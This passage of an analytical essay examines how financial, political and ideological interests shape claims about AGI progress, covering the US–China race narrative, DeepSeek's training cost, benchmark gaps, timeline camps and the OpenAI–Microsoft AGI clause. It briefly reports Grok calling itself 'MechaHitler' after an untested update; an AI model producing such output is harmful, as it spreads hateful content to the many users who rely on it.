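Satellites eventually supplied that evidence. The first successful CORONA satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. But ruling out a large missile force required checking everywhere the missiles might be. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of just over half the likely areas, and they cut their estimate sharply. The Air Force still estimated 50 launchers, partly because it thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy implied a substantial force.

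The new evidence didn't lower every count of Soviet weapons. The same estimate put medium-range launchers at 250–300, most of them within range of Europe, and the evidence strongly supported the earlier figure. Agencies have also underestimated Soviet progress. In 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

AI differs from the missile race in several ways. Satellites can count missile launchers, but they can't observe algorithms. On the other hand, Chinese labs publish many of their models for anyone to download and test, whereas the Soviet Union never let Americans test its missiles. Americans also feared that the Soviet Union was ahead when it was behind, while few people today claim that China leads in AI overall. The current disagreement is about how big the American lead is and whether China is trying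 to build AGI at all.

### What officials and labs claimed, and what they asked for

On 19 November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made pursuing AGI its top recommendation. MeriTalk reports that it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, meaning systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The commission also wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military.

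As evidence of urgency, the commission described the two countries as "neck and neck". The full sentence, given in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, adds that which country leads depends on the technology. The commission was judging critical technologies in general, so its statement is weak evidence of who was closer to AGI.

The labs made their own requests in March 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wrote that American labs were approaching AGI, that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake them by 2030, and that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material, without which, it argued, the race was effectively over. Google also wanted lighter state regulation and flexible copyright rules,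 but it warned that export controls could burden American cloud companies. Anthropic, which expected very powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027, asked for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new electricity for AI by 2027.

All three companies invoked competition with China, and each asked for things that would help its own business. Google sells cloud services abroad and Anthropic doesn't, which may partly explain why they disagreed about exports. But Anthropic also asked the government to test powerful models for national-security risks. Those tests would have covered Anthropic's own models, so it probably wasn't only trying to escape oversight.

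The race argument soon reached Congress, where Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who warned that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" against China. It also quotes advertisements that made the same point. But the argument doesn't always work. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

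That month the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI, having given OpenAI one in June. It wanted prototypes of AI agents for military and office work, which it presented as a way to keep an advantage over adversaries, and it said little about AGI. The maximum value of each contract was 2% of the $10 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI in 2023. The labs probably had more to gain from decisions about copyright, electricity and chips than from the contracts, although a first contract can lead to bigger ones.

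In November 2025, a year after the commission's report, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His executive order described a race for global technology dominance and borrowed the commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project, describing a national effort of similar urgency and ambition. But the project was much more ordinary than the commission's and didn't have AGI as a goal. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' computers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, and to try to show within 270 days that the platform could work on at least one scientific problem.

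By autumn 2026 officials were using grander terms. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Four days later Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asked the companies for internal controls and outside audits. Neither agreement depended on anyone having built a superintelligent system. This time officials used their most dramatic label yet to call for talks and safeguards rather than a faster programme, although Trump was also promising not to hold the industry back.

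### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese lab DeepSeek published the most disputed number in the AI race. In December 2024 its technical report on a model called V3 put the cost of training at $5.576 million. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million hours of processing on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

DeepSeek's figure for V3 covered only the final training run. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and, because it assumed the chips were rented, the cost of buying them. R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, needed further training on top of V3. DeepSeek later put the cost of that stage at $294,000 in a paper in Nature.

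Many people nevertheless compared $5.6 million with the billions that American labs were raising. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, which cut its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history. Investors feared that labs would need fewer chips. Nvidia praised DeepSeek's work and replied that running such models would require many chips.

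American commentators drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's R1. Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump said it was a wake-up call for American industry. Some critics of export controls took the low cost as proof that the controls had failed. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, said his understanding was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips and couldn't admit it, but he offered no public proof. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI had borne part of the real cost.

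Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so DeepSeek hadn't done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He thought V3 was roughly what one would expect from a model seven to ten months behind, given how fast costs were falling. He then argued that export controls mattered more than ever. As a competitor, Amodei has an interest in playing down DeepSeek, but his figure for Sonnet also undercut any impression that American labs needed billions to train a single model.

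The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That is consistent with the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model, because the smaller figure covers only one training run, while the servers can be used for many. DeepSeek seems to have been honest about what its figure measured. The exaggeration came from people who treated it as the cost of building a lab, or who took its narrow scope as evidence that DeepSeek had lied.

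### How far behind the Chinese models are

In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It measured the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones at four to eight months. The two comparisons differ slightly, but they overlap because many of the best open models were Chinese.

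The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI found V4 about level with GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek's report made it look comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. V4 scored 96–97% on three mathematics competition benchmarks, close to the best American model, GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose questions aren't public, it scored 46%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in a different programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. Private questions are harder to train on, whether deliberately or by accident, so they're probably a better guide to how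 a model will handle new work.

CAISI combined the results using a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. On its scale, every 200 points triples the odds that a model will solve a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4's. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

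Two of the three organisations are state bodies, and CAISI belongs to a government with a direct interest in the size of the gap. A small gap benefits officials who want a bigger budget, while a large one benefits those who want other countries to buy American AI. When CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, released its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded by declaring that American AI dominates.

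CAISI also built PortBench and the cybersecurity test on which V4 did badly, and it estimated the cybersecurity score from only some of the questions. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The ARC Prize Foundation, not the government, wrote ARC-AGI-2. CAISI also reported that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which it could have left out if it only wanted to flatter American companies. Eight months is a more credible overall figure than two, particularly since Epoch found a similar gap, though a customer who mainly needs mathematics might notice little difference.

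These comparisons can't show how far apart the countries' best systems are, because CAISI compared only models that labs had released to the public. Anthropic was already withholding Claude Mythos when CAISI ran its tests, so the real American lead may have been larger. A Chinese lab or military project could also be hiding a strong model. The possibility of a hidden model is the best argument for taking the race seriously on incomplete evidence, but analysts who reasoned the same way were wrong about Soviet missiles. Training a frontier model leaves physical traces, such as chip purchases and very large data centres. Epoch uses satellite images to track the data centres, although a project spread over many ordinary sites would be harder to spot.

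### Whether China is racing for AGI

Even an accurate measure of the gap between the United States and China doesn't show that they have the same goal. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. He criticises American commissions, think tanks and industry-funded campaigners for warning of a race that China does not appear to have joined. He has argued elsewhere that the story of a race could be self-fulfilling, because a country that believes its rival is racing for decisive power has a reason to start racing too.

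Lawfare adds that AI competition has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks too quickly for a leader to keep it to itself. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, also challenges the idea of a contest with a single winner. These critics have commitments too. Ó hÉigeartaigh works on AI risk and governance, and international cooperation looks more achievable if China isn't racing.

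Chinese policy has mostly emphasized industry and applications over AGI. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it measured progress largely by the size of the industry. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, and gave no date for AGI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to face up to China's gaps in AI and to focus on applications. At a conference in Shanghai that July, the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global cooperation body and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China has good reason to talk this way because it wants the United States to loosen its chip controls, so its speeches are weaker evidence than its spending.

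The strongest evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his goal was AGI and that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a certainty and superintelligence as the ultimate aim. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and its shares rose sharply that day, so his forecast deserves the same caution as an American executive's. Further evidence comes from a January 2025 study of Wuhan by William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They argued that China was pursuing AGI by a different route, in which AI learns from being built into a city's industry and services. If they are right, counting large language models would miss part of the effort.

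Some Chinese researchers have been less confident than their executives. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was less than a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years. Just after Zhipu sold shares to the public, its founder, Tang Jie, suggested that the gap might be widening. His remark must have been unwelcome to Zhipu's investors, which makes it more persuasive, although he would also have had reason to make it if he wanted more chips.

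Alibaba plans to spend far less than its American rivals. In 2025 it promised at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. The four largest American spenders planned an average of about $180 billion each for 2026. On that evidence, China's companies are not spending as though they expect to win a sprint to AGI. But American export controls limit how many advanced chips they can buy, so the figures can't show how much they would spend without those controls.

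## How competing ideologies of AGI shape progress claims

Many people who make confident claims about AI have no financial or military stake in it, but they do have firm views about what AGI is and what society should do about it. Some of these views are easier to defend if AGI is near, others if it is far off or impossible. Like investors, people who hold these views can sincerely favor the timeline that suits them.

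### Four outlooks and the dates that suit them

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible because they expect it to cure diseases and make people richer. Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm invests heavily in AI, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". His argument is strongest if the benefits are close, because delay then does more harm. But a forecast that AGI is close may also alarm regulators, so accelerationists often predict large benefits from AI products while dismissing the idea that a system could escape human control. Andreessen wrote in another essay that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Slow progress toward AGI can also help the case against regulation. In August 2025, after GPT-5's cool reception, David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI and opposed regulation, posted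 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because no model had improved itself into a godlike superintelligence.

People who fear catastrophe think companies may build systems that nobody can control and that could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to building them in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A short timeline makes their warning urgent but leaves less time to negotiate a treaty or learn how to control such systems. A warning that names a year also loses credibility once that year has passed. Yudkowsky and Soares don't name one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put a year in the title of its scenario *AI 2027*, and Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) teased the group for how soon its timeline changed.

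Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count even electricity and the internet as "normal", and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into four stages, and Narayanan's slides for the World Bank use software as an example. A lab builds a language model, a company turns it into a code editor, individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually people and organisations reshape what they do around it. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster progress at the first doesn't necessarily speed up the last.

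Radiology is a common example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that he has since withdrawn his prediction, and that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

The prediction that AI will affect society slowly suits Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of building up defences across society instead of restricting what labs may release. The prediction doesn't rely on slow technical progress. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they write that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Their opponents doubt that people will adopt AI that cautiously. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, which called itself "MechaHitler"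 after an untested update in July 2025. Millions of people carried on asking it factual questions. The two camps later published a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which accepts that AI will mostly behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They mainly disagree about whether and when strong AGI will arrive, and how much it would change.

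Other critics reject the question. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con*, which Live Science excerpted in *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst* (2025), that companies use talk of AGI to sell products. Bender told GeekWire that even the term "artificial intelligence" "sells the tech as more than it is". She and Hanna described AI's boosters and doomers to KQED as flip sides of the same coin. According to Eye magazine, they think the doomers add to the hype and ignore the harm that AI already does to people and the planet. They want to deal with that harm now. Persuading people that AGI is a fantasy would help them more than a forecast of AGI in 2060, because even a distant AGI would draw attention away from present harm.

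Timnit Gebru, who founded the institute where Hanna works, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to enhance people with technology, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and funders and inherited from eugenics the aim of creating superior beings. They would rather engineers built systems with narrow, well-defined uses, which people can test properly.

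The label groups together people who want opposite things. Globaia's summary of the idea lists both Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel under rationalism. Yudkowsky wants to stop AGI. According to the Washington Post, Thiel named Yudkowsky in private lectures in 2025 as the kind of person who might be the Antichrist, because he would halt science. Shared intellectual ancestry is therefore a poor guide to which timeline someone will favour.

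### Researchers who object to AGI claims

Two papers asked machine-learning researchers to change how they talk about AGI. Patrick Altmeyer and three colleagues made the narrower request in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024). They examined a common experiment in which researchers train a simple program, called a probe, to predict a fact about the world from the numbers inside a language model. If the probe can predict a city's location, for example, people may conclude that the model understands geography.

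Altmeyer and his colleagues ran similar tests on much simpler systems, including random projections, which mix data using random numbers. The probes recovered useful information from these too, although nobody thinks a random projection is close to AGI. The team also trained probes to read inflation from a language model's response to text about the economy. These probes also reacted to sentences about growing numbers of birds. The results are a good reason not to treat a successful probe as a sign of AGI, but they don't affect other evidence, such as a model's ability to solve unpublished mathematics problems.

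In the 2025 paper that collected rival definitions of AGI, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors also asked researchers to stop treating AGI as the goal of their field. They warn of a "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of incentives and circumstances rather than merit. Researchers who all say "AGI" may also believe they agree when they mean different things. They recommend specific goals chosen by a wider range of people. That advice could be sound whether AGI is two years away or 50, and it comes partly from inside the industry, since several co-authors worked for AI companies, including Google.

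### Jessica Taylor's case against short timelines

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at Yudkowsky's research institute, wrote a blog post that called short AGI timelines a scam. She argued that three pressures could leave the public with false beliefs even if nobody deliberately lied.

The first was money. Leaders who promise results soon tend to get more funding, and Taylor's example was Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union chose his Human Brain Project for a large grant in 2013. Hundreds of neuroscientists criticised the project in an open letter the next year, and it never produced the simulation he had promised. (Taylor put its funding at €1.3 billion, about twice what the project eventually cost.)

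The second pressure Taylor described was fear of rivals. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, which cost about $400 million and never produced the promised AI. She compared fears of being left behind to the missile gap, and said she had heard similar reasoning in conversations about AI safety. People argued that DeepMind or China would build AGI carelessly, so a more responsible group had to build it first. They also wanted to discuss strategy in private, which kept outsiders from checking their reasoning.

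Finally, Taylor argued that AI researchers discouraged critics. They shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he attacked their methods in 1965. In 2018 researchers told Gary Marcus, a psychologist who doubts that neural networks are enough for AGI, that he should propose an alternative or raise his criticism within the field instead of in the press. If only people with a rival method may criticise, the public will mostly hear from people who think some method will work. Taylor concluded that the public was "being duped into believing a lie", and cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

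The blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, objected in the comments that she could have made an equally good case for bias toward long timelines. He said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, and that many of the researchers she criticised were professors. Someone replied that nonprofits and universities also gain when people need advice about a dangerous new technology. Another commenter thought AI researchers leaned toward long timelines, because those who had lived through earlier funding collapses feared another if they promised too much. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, had said publicly that AGI was far off.

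Taylor's evidence about critics was the weakest part of her post. Zachary Lipton, one of the professors she quoted, said he was more sceptical about AGI than Marcus. He had objected to Marcus claiming credit for points that others had also made. Taylor added a note to her post. Alexander and others also disliked calling what might be honest but biased reasoning a "scam".

The executives' ten years won't be up until 2029, so it's too early to say whether they were wrong. But Taylor wrote that she would have published something very different, or nothing, if she had found the technical arguments for near-term AGI convincing. AI has since advanced much faster than her post led readers to expect. Six years later, one of the 2019 commenters returned and admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. The commenter thought the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right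 that people underrated AI.

Taylor may still have been right about the pressures. Suppose researchers expect AGI in 40 years but tell the public 30 because it helps with funding. If AGI arrives after 15 years, the public estimate was biased, but anyone who corrected for the bias would have ended up further from the truth.

A forecast from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, also fits her argument badly. In 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra published a report whose best guess for the arrival date was around 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that date now looks implausibly late. Open Philanthropy had good reason to make AI risk sound urgent, yet its forecast was apparently too late.

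### What sceptics gain, and what they did when they were wrong

A forecast of failure can also win an audience. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed people. The essay was already the most influential thing either of them had done, and they were expanding it into a book and had renamed their newsletter after it. But they told their new readers that one disappointing model was no reason to accept the argument, which is about how slowly people adopt technology. Opinion has since swung back. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism about short timelines during 2025, followed by a rush of experts in early 2026 who thought an intelligence explosion was imminent.

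Others have more money at stake. LeCun, who says large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI. The company reportedly raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Its investors stand to gain if he is right, although he held that view long before he started the company.

Some sceptics have publicly changed their minds. In early 2022 the forecaster Matthew Barnett offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. By the end of the year he had written in *Updating my AI timelines* that his views had changed substantially. In 2025 he co-founded a company that aims to automate work, but that stake came too late to explain the change. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published examples of GPT-3's "cluelessness" in 2022. A year later he said that AI's progress had shaken his core beliefs and terrified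 him.

Marcus has been less willing to revise his views. In March 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep-learning models have since solved mathematics problems far beyond the systems of that year. He argues that they still make things up, and that the labs' growing use of tools such as code interpreters supports his old case for combining neural networks with explicit rules. The second point has some merit, but anyone who took the title as a forecast would have badly underestimated later progress. Transformer's list of bad takes from 2025 includes Marcus too, along with Mark Zuckerberg and Transformer's own staff.

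People can also keep defending a claim after its examples fail if the claim was never about performance. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. They showed that GPT-2 gave useless advice about fending off a bear with sticks and couldn't reliably complete "three plus five equals". Current models do both easily. Bender can answer that a correct reply doesn't prove understanding, and her argument about meaning may be sound. But if a model can reply correctly without understanding, her argument can't be used to predict what future models will be able to do.

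Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their central claim almost tautological, and that if they are wrong they will probably be completely wrong. They have nonetheless made some testable predictions, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claims that it now does, but relies partly on traders' accounts of their own profits, and those who lost money had less reason to talk. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had already argued against the prediction.

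They also predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This seriously challenges the prediction, although giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests.

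They have made some concessions in response to other evidence. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in the newsletter that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released it or the code. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents could do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

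Some sceptics are certain of a crash. In the post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, an effective altruist critical of the movement's focus on AGI predicts a financial crash far larger than the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and hopes it will lead to soul-searching. As of October 2026, no such crash had happened.

### Who pays for the commentary

The largest recent sums have gone into American elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. Far more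 of the known industry money therefore goes to opponents of strict rules than to supporters, although Public First Action has other donors.

It is hard to tell how much this spending affects beliefs about AI. Some of Leading the Future's early advertisements didn't mention AI, since a committee can help elect a friendly candidate by talking about immigration. Its nonprofit arm tried to influence opinion more directly with a $10 million campaign about AI's benefits.

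Philanthropists pay for much of the research on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, offered about $40 million that year for technical work on AI safety. It has also funded Epoch AI, RAND and the Georgetown centre whose researchers studied AI in Wuhan. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz has therefore funded warnings about AI while also being an early investor in Anthropic, which sells it.

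Grants like these can produce a selection effect even if funders never ask for a particular result, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply. But the results don't always suit the funders. METR relies on donations, many from people concerned about AI risk, and it published the trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

Journalism has backers on both sides. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include Coefficient Giving, places reporters in newsrooms and publishes Transformer. Tarbell says its donors have no control over coverage. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, and promised that the show would keep its editorial independence.

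Critics of AGI also have donors. Gebru's institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations that included Ford and MacArthur. In October 2025 MacArthur and nine other foundations promised $500 million over five years to give the public more say over AI. Their priorities include democracy, education and work, so they will probably favour research on harms people can already see over research on AGI.

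### Why a belief's origin doesn't show that it's false

Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Each of the four camps makes it easy for its rivals' critics to commit this fallacy, and each has made arguments that can tempt its own readers to commit it too.

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that professional AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers". Many earn their living by studying AI risk, as epidemiologists do by studying epidemics. Their salaries are a reason to check their arguments, but are not evidence of whether a particular AI system would obey its owners.

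Gebru and Torres's history of TESCREAL could similarly mislead a reader about whether AGI can be built. If they are right about TESCREAL's links to eugenics, that is a good reason to ask who would benefit from AGI and who would be harmed. But engineers might still succeed in building AGI, just as a rocket can reach orbit whatever its designer's politics.

Narayanan and Kapoor remark that their view would count as sceptical "only in the Silicon Valley bubble". This helps explain why technologists find them conservative, but a view common in Silicon Valley may still be correct. Their case doesn't depend on the remark, since they argue separately that organisations change slowly.

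In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay spread because people wanted it to be true. Wishful thinking may explain the essay's success, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and oliviahelens concedes in the same post that the two are "probably closer to right than wrong" about the labour market in 2035.

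## What happened when contracts depended on AGI

Most of the interests described so far reward a speaker for changing what other people believe. Between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI also had a contract with Microsoft under which a declaration of AGI would itself have moved money and rights from one company to the other. Researchers can rarely see what a speaker would gain from a particular claim, but these two companies wrote the reward down, changed it several times and then removed it. Researchers can therefore examine what OpenAI said and did as the terms changed.

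### How the AGI clause changed

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026) collected this wording and most of the later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. "Pre-AGI" meant that Microsoft's rights would stop at AGI. This limit suited OpenAI's stated mission, since a nonprofit that wanted AGI to benefit everyone had a reason not to promise it to one company. But OpenAI's own board could declare that AGI had arrived, as eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025) explains, and OpenAI stood to gain from doing so.

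Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some Microsoft executives never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable". Microsoft accepted it because it was far behind in AI in 2019.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic output, but the definition is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft added a second test, "sufficient AGI". OpenAI would pass it by developing systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. The Information put that sum at about $100 billion in one report and about $92 billion in another.

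This test makes more sense as a rule about repayment than as a definition of intelligence, since a company could earn $100 billion from ordinary software, or build AGI and give it away. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and under this test they would lose their rights only once the company had something that could pay them in full. The word "able" was the weak point because, as Landymore notes, OpenAI didn't have to earn the profits, so the test depended on a forecast. WIRED reported that Microsoft would have had to agree that OpenAI had passed, although OpenAI's board could still declare AGI on its own under the charter's definition.

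In October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's board would no longer have the final decision on whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's licence for models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Nolan (2025) concluded in Fortune that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership and gained a large stake in the new company.

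The announcement didn't explain who would choose the experts or what definition they would use. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and process hadn't changed, but they published neither.

Two months later they abandoned both. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. Microsoft posted the same terms. Neither announcement mentions AGI, but Willison and The Verge concluded that the clause was no longer in force. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the companies reopened the contract because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared this would breach the existing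 terms. If so, the clause ended because of a dispute over cloud sales, and its removal is weak evidence of how close either company thought AGI was.

| Version | Who decided | What a declaration would change | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 licence for "pre-AGI" technology | OpenAI's board | Microsoft would have no rights to AGI itself | OpenAI |
| 2023 "sufficient AGI" test | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement | Microsoft's exclusive rights would end, and OpenAI could sell through other clouds | OpenAI |
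| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an independent panel | Revenue payments, access to research methods and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end; the licence for models and products would continue | OpenAI, but less than before |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Neither company |

### What a declaration was worth

The companies haven't published the percentage of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. The Decoder gives 20% for payments in the other direction, which Microsoft made on its sales of OpenAI's models until April 2026. Press reports have put OpenAI's rate at 20% too. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. The rest is arithmetic:

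0.20 × $20 billion = $4 billion a year.

That is roughly what OpenAI could have stopped paying if the panel had verified AGI at the start of 2026. Each percentage point above or below 20% in the true rate would change the figure by $200 million. If Microsoft's payments to OpenAI had stopped as well, OpenAI would have gained less. In September 2026, Axios reported revenue of nearly $70 billion. The same rate would then give nearly $14 billion a year before the cap, but by that time a declaration could no longer stop the payments.

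Microsoft would have lost less than OpenAI saved, because it owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 deal. For each $4 billion OpenAI saved, Microsoft would have recovered roughly $1.1 billion through the value of its shares.

The panel also made a false declaration much less attractive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that declaring AGI saves OpenAI $20 billion over five years if the declaration stands, and that the resulting fight with Microsoft costs it $5 billion either way. If OpenAI's board decides and the courts uphold its decision half the time, a false declaration gains OpenAI an average of $5 billion (0.5 × 20 − 5). If an independent panel decides and would accept a false claim only one time in ten, OpenAI loses an average of $3 billion (0.1 × 20 − 5).

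A small change in investors' beliefs can be worth more than even the full $4 billion a year. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in early 2026, so a 1% rise would be worth about $8.5 billion to its shareholders. When OpenAI's executives talked about AGI, they therefore probably had more to gain from investors than from the clause, except when they were using the clause to bargain with Microsoft.

### Using AGI as a bargaining chip

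They had the most reason to do so in the first half of 2025. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring and risked losing $20 billion in funding without it. Microsoft wanted to keep its access to OpenAI's technology after AGI, so OpenAI had a stronger bargaining position if Microsoft believed OpenAI might soon declare AGI.

The two chief executives' views on AGI matched their companies' interests. Sam Altman believed OpenAI would soon be able to declare AGI, according to the Journal's sources. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025 that "us self-claiming some AGI milestone" was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". He suggested watching instead for the world economy to grow by 10% a year, a standard that would have let Microsoft keep its rights for a long time.

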